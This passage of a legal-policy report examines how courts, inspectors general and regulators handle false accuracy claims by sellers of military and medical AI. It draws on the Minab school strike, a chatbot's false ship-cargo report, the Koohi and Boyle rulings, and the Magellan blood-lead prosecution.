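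Before the government invoked state secrets, Judge Paez ruled in *United States Ex Rel. Schwartz v. TRW Inc* (2000) that Schwartz could not pursue the fraud claim without a lawyer, because the claim belonged to the United States. He gave her 60 days to find one.

### How the state secrets privilege works

The privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case if disclosing it would endanger national security. Only the government can invoke it, though it may do so in a dispute between private parties. The modern procedure comes from the Supreme Court's 1953 decision in *US v. Reynolds*:

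1. The head of the department responsible makes a formal claim after personally considering the matter. In a contract case before the Federal Circuit (1993), the acting Air Force secretary signed a public declaration and a more detailed classified one, which the judges read privately.
2. The judge decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. The judge looks harder at the claim if the other side badly needs the evidence, but does not always examine the evidence itself.
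3. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence is out. The privilege is absolute, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Northrop Corporation v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1984), so no amount of need can overcome it.
4. The judge decides whether the case can continue without the evidence.

A case can often continue after the government invokes the state secrets privilege. *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration* describes a suit against the contractor CACI by Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib prison. The Pentagon invoked the privilege three times to block particular evidence, but the case still went to trial, and in 2024 a jury awarded the plaintiffs $42 million.

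Judges dismiss a case over state secrets for one of three main reasons. The plaintiff may be unable to prove the claim without the secret evidence, the defendant may be unable to present a valid defence without it, or the whole subject may be so sensitive that any trial would risk disclosure. A court dismissed *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, a 1991 case over an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS *Stark*, for the first reason. The suit alleged that companies had negligently designed, tested and marketed the ship's defences. In a related suit before the Fifth Circuit (1992), the plaintiffs offered 2,500 pages of documents they said were public. They also lost, because the court thought a trial would inevitably risk exposing secrets.

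Berman and Senator Charles Grassley made a similar argument for Schwartz. GAO had published an unclassified account of the test after the Pentagon reviewed it, so Berman thought a court could hear at least some of her claims. This was a good reason to try part of the case, but a judge cannot decide from an unclassified summary which seconds of sensor data TRW should have used.

The history of *Reynolds* gives judges some reason to check the government's claims of secrecy. The case concerned a 1948 bomber crash that killed three civilian engineers, and the Court accepted the Air Force's claim without reading the accident report. Stephens (2003), in *Supreme Court Filing Claims Air Force, Government Fraud in 1953 Case*, found no obviously sensitive material in the declassified report, only evidence that the Air Force was to blame. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press'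 *Original 'state secrets' case papers not 'fraud on court'* (2005), an appeals court declined in 2005 to find fraud because the government's statements had an "obviously reasonable" truthful interpretation.

The Justice Department can also use its power to dismiss a whistleblower's suit without invoking the state secrets privilege. It did so in a case against Raytheon over an electronic device, citing classified information and the cost of the litigation. The trial judge relied partly on a secret filing, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *USA ex rel. Steven Mateski* (2015). Schwartz lost a separate suit against Raytheon in 2005 on similar grounds.

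### When secrecy hurts the government's own claim

The government can lose money by keeping secrets. In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft. The companies fell behind, and the Navy cancelled the contract and demanded the return of $1.35 billion. They replied that the government had withheld what it already knew about stealth technology, but the state secrets privilege kept them from proving it.

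In *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States* (2011), Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the right response was to leave both sides where they stood when the suit began. The Navy could not recover its $1.35 billion, and the companies could not collect the further sums they wanted. Scalia reasoned that both parties to such a contract accept the risk that secrecy will prevent a court from deciding who failed to perform.

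Under this rule, whoever holds the money when the dispute starts tends to keep it. For example, the Pentagon might agree to buy the fictional Larkspur model for $40 million over two years. If it stops paying after $10 million and secrecy blocks the vendor's otherwise valid defence, the vendor keeps the $10 million and the Pentagon keeps the other $30 million. A buyer of classified AI therefore has a strong reason to test before it pays. The decision concerned a contract claim, and it is less clear how far it would apply to a fraud suit.

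In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court made press reports less useful to plaintiffs facing the state secrets privilege. A Guantánamo detainee wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about a secret prison in Poland. Many news reports had described the prison, but the Court upheld the privilege because the contractors' testimony would amount to official confirmation.

### A language model on a classified network

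In a suit over Larkspur's accuracy, the evidence would probably divide as follows:

| Evidence | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Officers' prompts and the model's answers | Secret, because they show what the military was looking for |
| The Pentagon's test reports and the model's scores on them | Mostly secret, because an enemy could exploit a known weakness |
| Strike records | Mostly secret |
| The accuracy figure in the contract | Depends on the contract |
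| The company's tests on commercial documents | Usually not secret |
| Advertising and public model documentation | Not secret |

A plaintiff's best chance is a case based on the last three rows. Suppose Larkspur's engineers measured 81 per cent accuracy on Persian newspapers and reported it to the sales director in a memo, and the company then promised 98 per cent on Persian text in an unclassified bid. A court could compare the memo with the bid without learning anything about a strike.

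The vendor's defence could still depend on secret evidence. The vendor might say that Larkspur scored 98 per cent on the Pentagon's own reports, or that officials learned the real figure from a classified test and kept paying. Asserting such a defence should not be enough to end the case. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2007 that a defence blocked by the privilege must have merit, not just be plausible, to justify dismissal. That gives the judge a reason to examine the evidence privately.

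The military will find it harder to keep its use of a model secret once officials have described that use in public, as the Pentagon's AI chief did for Grok in a court filing. But the details can stay protected. In a suit over the CIA's secret transfers of prisoners, a judge distinguished the government's general admission that the programme existed from confirmation of particular facts (Chesney 2007). A judge could likewise accept that Grok works inside Maven and still exclude evidence of its error rate.

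The Pentagon could make a later dispute easier to try in court by putting an unclassified test in the contract alongside the classified one. But it may be difficult to make the unclassified test resemble real intelligence reports closely enough for a failure to be useful evidence.

### Routes that can use classified evidence

Inspectors general have investigators with security clearances, and Congress can ask them to open an inquiry, as senators did in 2026. The Pentagon inspector general's criminal investigators spent more than two years on Schwartz's allegations. An inspector general can recommend action or refer a case to prosecutors but can't order a vendor to repay anything. The defense secretary can halt some inquiries on national security grounds if Congress is told why. The public may also learn little of what inspectors general find. After National Security Agency employees complained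 about waste in Trailblazer, a surveillance programme, about 90 per cent of the inspector general's public report was blacked out.

Prosecutors can use classified evidence under a 1980 law that lets a judge replace secret documents with summaries or agreed facts. If the government withholds something the defendant needs, the judge can dismiss the charge. Civil courts have no equivalent statute. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sealed v. Sealed*, a judge in Washington refused in 2004 to apply the criminal rules to a former drug agent's lawsuit. An appeals court revived the case in 2007.

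Suspension from contracting is quicker. A Pentagon official can suspend a company on "adequate evidence" of misconduct, usually for up to a year while an investigation continues, and can then bar it from new contracts, generally for up to three years. The official does not need a court's permission, though the company can respond. These measures protect future purchases but recover no money. Existing contracts can continue, and the department can make exceptions for compelling reasons, as it probably would if officers relied on the model in a war.

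A vendor and the Pentagon can take a contract dispute to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, where people with clearances can in principle handle classified material. The state secrets privilege can still be a problem there, as it was in the A-12 case, even though the lawyers had some access to secret information. The board cannot decide fraud claims, and whistleblowers and injured civilians cannot use this route.

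Congressional committees can hear secret testimony, demand test results, withhold funds and request GAO audits, but they cannot award damages and they depend on the Defense Department for documents. GAO waited almost four months for key papers on TRW's software and published its findings nearly five years after the flight test. Long before then, Boeing, which became the missile defence programme's lead contractor in 1998, had chosen Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own.

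## The Minab school, a Chinese ship and Iran Air Flight 655: tracing errors and suing contractors

A fraud suit like Nira Schwartz's recovers money for the government. People hurt in a strike would need a different kind of suit, and they would have to find out what went wrong before they could blame a seller. Two incidents from the Iran war show how difficult that is. An American missile apparently hit a school because a target record was years out of date, and armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. Nobody has publicly traced either incident to a false capability claim.

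A mistake in a targeting workflow can have four kinds of cause, and several often combine:

- **Bad data:** the information going in was wrong or out of date.
- **Model error:** the information was sound, but the model misread it or made something up.
- **Integration fault:** each part worked on its own, but the system failed to pass the right information between them.
- **Human failure to check:** somebody had a chance to catch the mistake and missed it.

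The military is normally responsible for its own databases and its officers' checks, the developer for the model, and the integrator for the connections between systems. But a sales claim can shift some of that responsibility. If an integrator promises that its software will catch outdated records, it becomes partly responsible for the military's bad data.

### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian officials later put the toll above 175.

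The evidence that the United States fired the missile is strong, though the country has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk strike next to the school, and that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

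The school building used to be part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. According to a *New York Times* report relayed by SpaceWar, Central Command officers set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. A source told CNN that officials knew within days how the mistake had happened: "It was obviously old info." Analysts had been unable to update all the target information before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

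AI's role in this is much less clear. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, states that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so officers probably used it for this one. But Maven is also used after someone has chosen a target. Klare reports that it identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, including which munitions to use, so it could have matched a missile to the school's coordinates without having selected the school as a target.

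Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the mistake to people. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that a chatbot such as Claude, which then ran inside Maven, apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. These accounts are plausible, but they come mostly from anonymous officials and outside analysts. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

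The official inquiry could settle this, but the Pentagon has been slow to finish it. By 5 March, an initial internal investigation had found that American forces were likely responsible. A fuller one began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the investigation as in its final stages. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen senators demanded the findings on 13 July, giving the Pentagon a week, and that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. As of 22 September, the Pentagon had not published the findings.

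### Four causes at Minab

The Decoder, citing a *Los Angeles Times* report, says an analyst had noted that the building was a school, but the military's systems were not connected and the people preparing the strike missed the note. If so, old data does not fully explain the error, because the military had the right information and failed to get it to them.

| Possible cause | Public evidence |
|---|---|
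| Bad data | Strong. Several news organisations' sources describe an old record that still treated the school as part of the base. |
| Model error | None so far. Nobody has published a wrong answer about the school from any model. |
| Integration fault | Some. The analyst's note apparently existed but did not reach the people who needed it. |
| Human failure to check | Strong, though the reason for it is unclear. |

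The school was easy to find because it had run a public website for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and satellite images showed its new walls and separate entrance. Semafor points out that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The Pentagon had also ended its programme for preventing civilian harm in 2025, which left fewer people whose job was to request such checks.

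Speed may have contributed. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told MyJoyOnline that prioritising speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification of targets". The concern is reasonable on the opening day of a war, although planners presumably had some time to check fixed targets beforehand.

### What would connect the school to a seller

Injured people usually sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. In many American states, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm if another person reasonably acts on it. This rule covers harm to third parties whom the speaker should have expected to endanger. It suits lawsuits over a vendor's false statements about what its model can do, because the family of a person killed in a strike never dealt with the vendor.

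To use it, the Minab families would have to prove roughly the following:

1. Before the strike, a seller made a specific claim that was false, and was at least careless in making it.
2. The military relied on the claim, for example by dropping a check it would otherwise have made.
3. The software failed in this strike at the very thing the seller had claimed it could do.
4. The school would probably have been spared if the seller had told the truth.

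A promise to detect outdated target records would be the most relevant claim, but no evidence has emerged that Palantir or any developer made one before the strike. Palantir could also reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency owned the data. The head of Palantir's British business has argued, according to MyJoyOnline, that militaries decide how to use its targeting software. That is a good answer to a complaint about the decision to strike, but not to a complaint that Palantir misdescribed what its software could detect.

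The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made to Maven since the strike. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the military's official databases on its own. The changes suggest that Maven previously did some of this badly or not at all, but that would support a claim against Palantir only if Palantir had said otherwise. American evidence rules also generally bar a plaintiff from using a defendant's later repairs to prove that a product was defective, though the plaintiff may use them to show that a repair was possible if the defendant denies it.

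Vendors may make more specific claims in future. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, and a vendor that promises fewer civilian deaths is making a claim that somebody could try to test. On the day TIME published the article, the monitoring group Airwars released an analysis of early military AI in Somalia that found no evidence the technology had reduced harm (Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*). That technology is much older, so the analysis is weak evidence about Maven today.

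A plaintiff can sometimes use simple arithmetic to prove that a false claim made the difference. Suppose the seller of Larkspur, the fictional model, claims that it flags 95 of every 100 outdated target records, when it flags only 60. A command believes the claim and drops a manual review that would have caught 30 of the 40 records Larkspur misses. If one of those 40 leads to a strike on a school, there is a 75 per cent chance that the review would have prevented it. In principle, that would be enough in a civil case, where the plaintiff has to show only that the false claim more likely than not made the difference.

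If the review would have caught only 15 of the 40, the chance falls to 37.5 per cent and the plaintiff would probably lose. The plaintiff would also lose if the command was going to drop the review anyway to save time. Judges tend to be wary of purely statistical proof, so a good case would also need evidence about why Larkspur missed this particular record.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

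In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated in the American military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September that the military had used AI for the report and that it was false (Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The error nearly led the US to intercept the ship, according to the fullest summary of CNN's story (Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

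An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that nuclear components were on board. The analyst then used AI to write this up in the military's usual format for intelligence. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

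CNN's account does not identify the vendor. Brittiney V (2026), in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot was commercial or built by the government. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the mistake to any of the companies with Pentagon agreements.

Model error is the obvious explanation here, and the sources blame the chatbot directly. But the published facts don't quite rule out the alternatives. An investigator with the system's logs could separate them by comparing what the chatbot received with what it wrote:

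- If the manifest listed pump parts and the chatbot turned them into nuclear components, the model made the error.
- If the search tool gave the chatbot a manifest or an intercept about another ship, the fault was in the integration.
- If an intercept about the right ship was itself mistaken, the data was bad.

CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying, so an outsider can't make this comparison.

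The analyst circulated the conclusion without verifying it, which was a human failure. The second use of AI made matters worse by putting a chatbot's guess in the familiar format of a vetted report. CNN found that the military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Other people did catch the mistake, which is some evidence that human review works, but they caught it very late.

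To connect this to a vendor, an investigator would first need to identify the vendor and then find out what it had claimed about the task. If the vendor had said that its chatbot supported every conclusion with a source, and the chatbot had cited nothing or a document that did not mention nuclear parts, the link would be fairly direct. As in a fraud case, an honest published warning that the chatbot could invent facts would help the vendor.

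Even then, an injury suit would fail because nobody was hurt. The government could try to recover what it had spent on the product, and perhaps the cost of the aborted operation if the contract allowed it.

### The senators' request

Three days after CNN's report, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, the senior Democrats on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels, called for investigations of both incidents. They asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to give inspectors general unrestricted access, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also wanted the inspectors to look for other serious failures of AI-enabled targeting that the government had not disclosed, and more of the findings to be made public.

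The senators cited public reports that an "AI-targeting platform" had relied on outdated geospatial data at Minab. This wording suggests bad data more than model error, but IANS notes that the senators released nothing that independently established either. The senators' main complaint was that the Pentagon had put speed ahead of governance. An inquiry would also have to collect the vendors' bids, test results and warnings to be useful in a liability case, and the senators' reported requests do not mention these.

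Inspectors general are probably the best people to do this work because they can read classified logs, but no standing rule requires them to do it. The commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus argues that, after grave civilian harm, the Pentagon should have to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

### Flight 655 and the rule from Koohi

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship had the Aegis system, which uses radar and computers to track aircraft and guide missiles.

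Investigators could separate the causes of the Flight 655 shootdown because Aegis had recorded its data. The recordings showed the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards the ship. The Navy concluded that Aegis had worked properly and that the crew had misread it under stress. However, the main screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the Navy's review recommended looking at ways to display this. In a modern lawsuit, the plaintiff would blame the design and the vendor would blame the crew, each with some justification.

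Relatives of the victims sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis, alleging that the system was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), the federal appeals court for California and other western states rejected the claims against both without deciding whether Aegis was defective.

The claim against the government failed because people can sue the United States only where it has consented. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but it excludes claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in "time of war". The court held that this exclusion covers undeclared hostilities, such as those in the Gulf in 1988, and applies whether or not the military acted carefully. The Act also excludes claims arising in a foreign country, which by itself prevents the Minab families from suing the government under it.

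The claim against the companies was harder to dismiss, because the exception protects the government and does not mention contractors. The court reasoned that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against in combat, and that letting those people sue the weapon's manufacturer would create such a duty indirectly. It also saw little sense in compensating the few victims of negligence in a war when so many others suffer from deliberate violence by each side.

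The reasoning in *Koohi* closely fits the Minab strike, because officers aimed a missile at the school believing it was a military target, just as the *Vincennes* crew had believed of the airliner. The decision binds federal courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. In 1993, a federal trial judge there extended it to American victims in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft*, dismissing a suit by the families of Marines killed by a Maverick missile in the Gulf War.

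### Boyle and the three conditions

Contractors have a second defence, which does not depend on combat. It comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided six days before the *Vincennes* fired. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia but drowned because he could not get out of the helicopter. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the water pressure.

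The Court held by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against performance, which is the government's job. If a jury could punish the contractor for the government's choice, contractors would refuse the work or raise their prices.

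A commercial AI model fits these conditions badly. Scalia gave the example of a government officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and the helicopters happen to have hatches that open outwards. The government has no significant interest in that feature, so a state can hold the maker liable for it. An officer who licenses a commercial language model is in much the same position, because nobody at the Pentagon chose how the model represents Persian place names.

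The vendor's defence is stronger when the Pentagon asked for the feature that caused the harm. If the Pentagon ordered a military version that refuses fewer requests, and approved the details, the vendor could argue that the government decided the model should not refuse. The vendor could not use that approval to excuse coordinates the model invented. Some appeals courts have also held that the government approves a design if it reorders the product after learning of the defect, so a vendor might benefit if the Pentagon renewed its licence after seeing poor test results.

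A dishonest seller can also lose the defence if the contract includes an accuracy figure. If the specification requires Larkspur to get 98 per cent of coordinates right and it gets 81 per cent right, it did not conform, so the defence fails. Without a figure, the specification may be too vague for the defence to apply.

Hiding a known defect also defeats the *Boyle* defence. Scalia explained that without the warning requirement, suppliers would have a reason to keep quiet about risks. If Larkspur's developer kept its engineers' 81 per cent result from the Pentagon, it could not use the defence for mistakes in reading Persian. But courts generally apply the requirement only to dangers the supplier actually knew about. A company that never tested its model in Persian might therefore keep the defence, although its ignorance could count as reckless under the False Claims Act.

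A company that sells the military a product of its own design can lose the contractor defence, as 3M did in the litigation over its Combat Arms earplugs. In 2018 3M paid $9.1 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act that it had knowingly sold the earplugs without disclosing a defect. Service members with hearing damage then sued. In 2020 a federal judge in Florida rejected the defence, largely because the Army had not approved reasonably precise specifications for the design. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay about $6 billion. The claims did not arise from strikes on anyone, so *Koohi* was not the obstacle it would be for Minab.

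### What Hencely changed

Unlike *Boyle*, *Koohi* does not require a vendor to have warned the government of known defects, so a vendor that concealed one could lose its *Boyle* defence and still avoid liability because the harm happened in combat. The Supreme Court narrowed that combat protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* in April 2026.

In 2016 a suicide bomber attacked Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan, and badly injured an Army specialist, Winston Hencely. The bomber worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an engineering company. Army investigators mainly blamed Fluor for failing to supervise him. The federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states threw out Hencely's negligence suit because Fluor had been working within a combat operation under military command.

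The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law did not block the suit where the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct. Several appeals courts had previously protected contractors that were integrated into combat operations, even when they had allegedly broken the military's rules. After *Hencely*, working in a war is not enough to protect a contractor, but *Boyle* still protects one that did what the government told it to do.

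An AI vendor and an injured person would dispute which conduct counts. The injured person would point to the false accuracy claim, since the Pentagon never authorised Larkspur's seller to lie. The vendor would point to the missile launch, which the Pentagon ordered. The injured person seems to have the better argument, because the suit would be about the seller's statement and a court would not have to find the strike negligent.

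*Hencely* probably helps American soldiers more than the Minab families. The plaintiff was a soldier attacked by the enemy, so the Court did not have to decide what a contractor owes to people American forces aim at. A lower court could follow *Hencely* and still apply *Koohi*'s reasoning to a foreign civilian. If a strike on a wrong coordinate from Larkspur killed American troops, their families could argue that the military never meant to direct force at them and that *Bentzlin* is no longer good law.

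### Whether courts should allow these suits

The main argument against these suits is that juries would be judging military decisions. Even in a suit about a sales claim, the vendor could blame the commander, and both sides would then want evidence about why the commander struck. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, objected to letting state law intrude on the federal government's conduct of a war. The state secrets privilege could also end a suit, as it ended Schwartz's.

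The potential damages might also drive vendors away. At an invented figure of $5 million per death, 175 deaths would cost $875 million, about 22 times Larkspur's $40 million contract. Vendors would demand that the government cover the risk or pay much higher prices. Some of the more careful companies might leave first, because they would take the risk more seriously.

These objections are strong against suits over ordinary design choices, which involve trade-offs that the Pentagon is entitled to make, but much weaker when a company hid a bad test result. A commander cannot make a sensible trade-off using a false test result, and a vendor can avoid this kind of liability by disclosing the real one. Injury suits can also make a large difference to a company's incentives, judging by 3M, which settled with injured service members for more than 600 times what it had paid to resolve the government's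 fraud claim.

But a rule limited to concealed test results would help few victims. It would give the Minab families nothing if the cause was an old database record that no vendor had promised to catch. The government could pay them without a lawsuit, as it did after Flight 655. In 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, without admitting liability.

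## Blood-lead tests and hospital AI: legal consequences for false reliability claims in medicine

American makers of blood tests face a kind of supervision that military AI vendors do not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence for a company's claims before a test goes on sale, and prosecutors can charge its executives if they hide a fault afterwards. Magellan Diagnostics agreed to pay $42 million after hiding a fault in its blood-lead tests. Pieces Technologies, which advertised a very low error rate for the generative AI it sold to hospitals, settled with Texas over that rate without paying anything.

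The facts explain part of the difference, because Magellan admitted concealment and nobody proved that Pieces's figure was false. The two cases also fell under different laws. The FDA regulated Magellan's tests as medical devices, while Texas dealt with Pieces under a general statute against deceptive selling.

### How a seller's words create duties

Whether a product is a medical device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose for which the seller offers it. The FDA judges this from labels, advertising, salespeople's statements and the product's design. If the developer of the fictional Larkspur sells it to hospitals for "summarising long documents", it is probably not a device. But if a salesperson says that it spots early signs of sepsis in patients' notes, the same software has a diagnostic purpose, and the developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it, however well it works.

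The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Class II includes most AI that reads scans, and its makers usually need "clearance", which means showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III includes high-risk devices such as heart valves, which normally need full approval based on scientific evidence, often from clinical trials, that they are reasonably safe and effective. A separate route, De Novo, exists for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent.

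A device is "misbranded" if its labelling is false or misleading in any respect, and leaving out an important fact can make labelling misleading. Labelling includes manuals and brochures as well as the sticker on the box. A maker also misbrands a device by failing to file certain reports with the FDA.

The main duties after a sale have deadlines:

| What happens | What the maker must do | Deadline |
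|---|---|---|
| A device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury | Report it to the FDA | 30 days after learning of it |
| A device malfunctions in a way that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again | Report it to the FDA | 30 days after learning of it |
| A reportable event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | Report it to the FDA | 5 working days |
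| The maker corrects or withdraws a device to reduce a health risk | Report the correction or removal | 10 working days |
| The maker plans a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness | Obtain new clearance | Before selling the changed version |

The malfunction rule applies even if nobody has been hurt, so a maker that finds a dangerous fault in a product on the market breaks the law if it keeps quiet. Fraud law often lets a seller keep quiet as long as it has said nothing false.

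Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm. For most devices above the lowest risk class, makers must control and document how they design, test and change the product. FDA inspectors can read many of those records and compare them with the label, so the agency doesn't have to wait for a whistleblower.

### When executives are liable without knowing

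In 1971 FDA inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The agency wrote to the company's president, John Park, but inspectors found rodents again on their next visit. Park said he had delegated the problem to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on five misdemeanour counts, and the judge fined him $250.

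The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that Park had the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and failed to do so, but not that he intended it or took part in it. An officer can defend against such a charge by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

The rule also covers medical devices. A violation is a misdemeanour with up to a year in prison, or a felony with up to three years if the person meant to defraud or mislead. The rule gives executives a strong reason to ask what their engineers have found, though critics reasonably object to imprisoning people for something they did not know about. It also addresses a weakness of the False Claims Act, under which a company may escape liability if its engineers knew the real accuracy figure but the people who wrote the bid did not.

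### When federal approval blocks a patient's suit

Full approval can protect a maker from lawsuits by injured patients. In 1996 a doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery and inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the label's limit of 8. The balloon burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law over the catheter's design and labelling, among other things.

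The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Congress had barred states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court held that a jury verdict against an approved design would impose such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a state rule that matches a federal one, for example by departing from the approved design.

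Devices that went through clearance generally do not get this protection. In an earlier case over a pacemaker component, the Court noted that the FDA spent about 1,200 hours reviewing an application for full approval and about 20 on one for clearance. The protection makes sense when the agency made its own decision from honest data, but it is harder to justify when the maker misled the agency. Even so, the Court held in 2001 that patients cannot bring state claims for fraud on the FDA, which is the government's job to punish.

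### Magellan: what the company knew

Magellan, based in Billerica, Massachusetts, sold three devices that measured lead in blood. One of them, LeadCare II, accounted for more than half of all blood lead tests in the United States from 2013 through 2017. Lead can irreversibly harm children, and a falsely low result may prolong a child's exposure.

The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, set out the facts in *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*. In June 2013, while the FDA was reviewing a new device called LeadCare Ultra, Magellan learned that the device could give falsely low results for blood drawn from a vein. Tests that year indicated that LeadCare II, by far the company's highest-earning product, had the same fault, though most of its users tested blood from a finger prick.

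Magellan released LeadCare Ultra in December 2013 without telling customers or the FDA about the fault. Several months later, customers discovered it and complained. Although the company had known about the problem for more than a year, it replied that it had only recently identified it and had not seen it in clinical trials before the release.

In a 2014 letter, Magellan advised customers to let blood samples incubate for 24 hours before using one of the devices. Raymond (2025) reports for Reuters that the chief executive, Amy Winslow, edited the letter. Prosecutors said that the advice contradicted the label, on which Magellan had promised accurate results immediately, without incubation, and that the company had not notified the FDA before making the change. The letter may have prevented some bad results, but it also showed that Magellan no longer believed the claim on its label.

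Magellan notified the FDA about LeadCare Ultra in 2015. It did not tell the agency or its own customers about the fault in LeadCare II until November 2016, after Meridian Bioscience had bought Magellan for $66 million. LeadCare II was already in wide use in 2013, so if the fault required a malfunction report, Magellan was about three years late.

In 2017 the FDA asked when Magellan had first discovered the problem. A representative said it was after customers complained in late 2014, and the company then sent a timeline that left out its 2013 studies. The FDA eventually found that the devices could not accurately test blood from a vein. Magellan recalled them for that use, and the agency warned the public.

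### Magellan: who paid

Magellan pleaded guilty to two counts of misbranding. Lincoln Daily News' *Medical device company to pay $42 million* describes the violations as failures to notify the FDA of the malfunction in time. The prosecutors' announcement, *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices* (2024), reports that on 9 October 2024 Judge Patti Saris ordered the company to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients. A U.S. Department of Justice release gives the fine as $28.1 million, which looks like a transposition of digits because only the lower figure brings the total to $42 million.

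The total is nearly two thirds of what Meridian paid for the business. Prosecutors also agreed to defer felony fraud conspiracy charges for two years while the company cooperated. The payment to patients covers only financial losses they can demonstrate, but it is more than the victims of a false claim would get from a False Claims Act case.

Prosecutors had charged three executives in April 2023. The charges included wire fraud and conspiracy, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Amy Winslow, Hossein Maleknia, and Reba Daoust*. All three made plea deals in March 2025, and Judge Saris sentenced them that autumn, as the prosecutors reported in *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*.

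| Executive | Guilty plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Amy Winslow, chief executive | One felony count of misbranding | One year of home detention and a $10,000 fine |
| Hossein Maleknia, chief operating officer | Two felony counts of misbranding | Nine months of home detention and a $20,000 fine |
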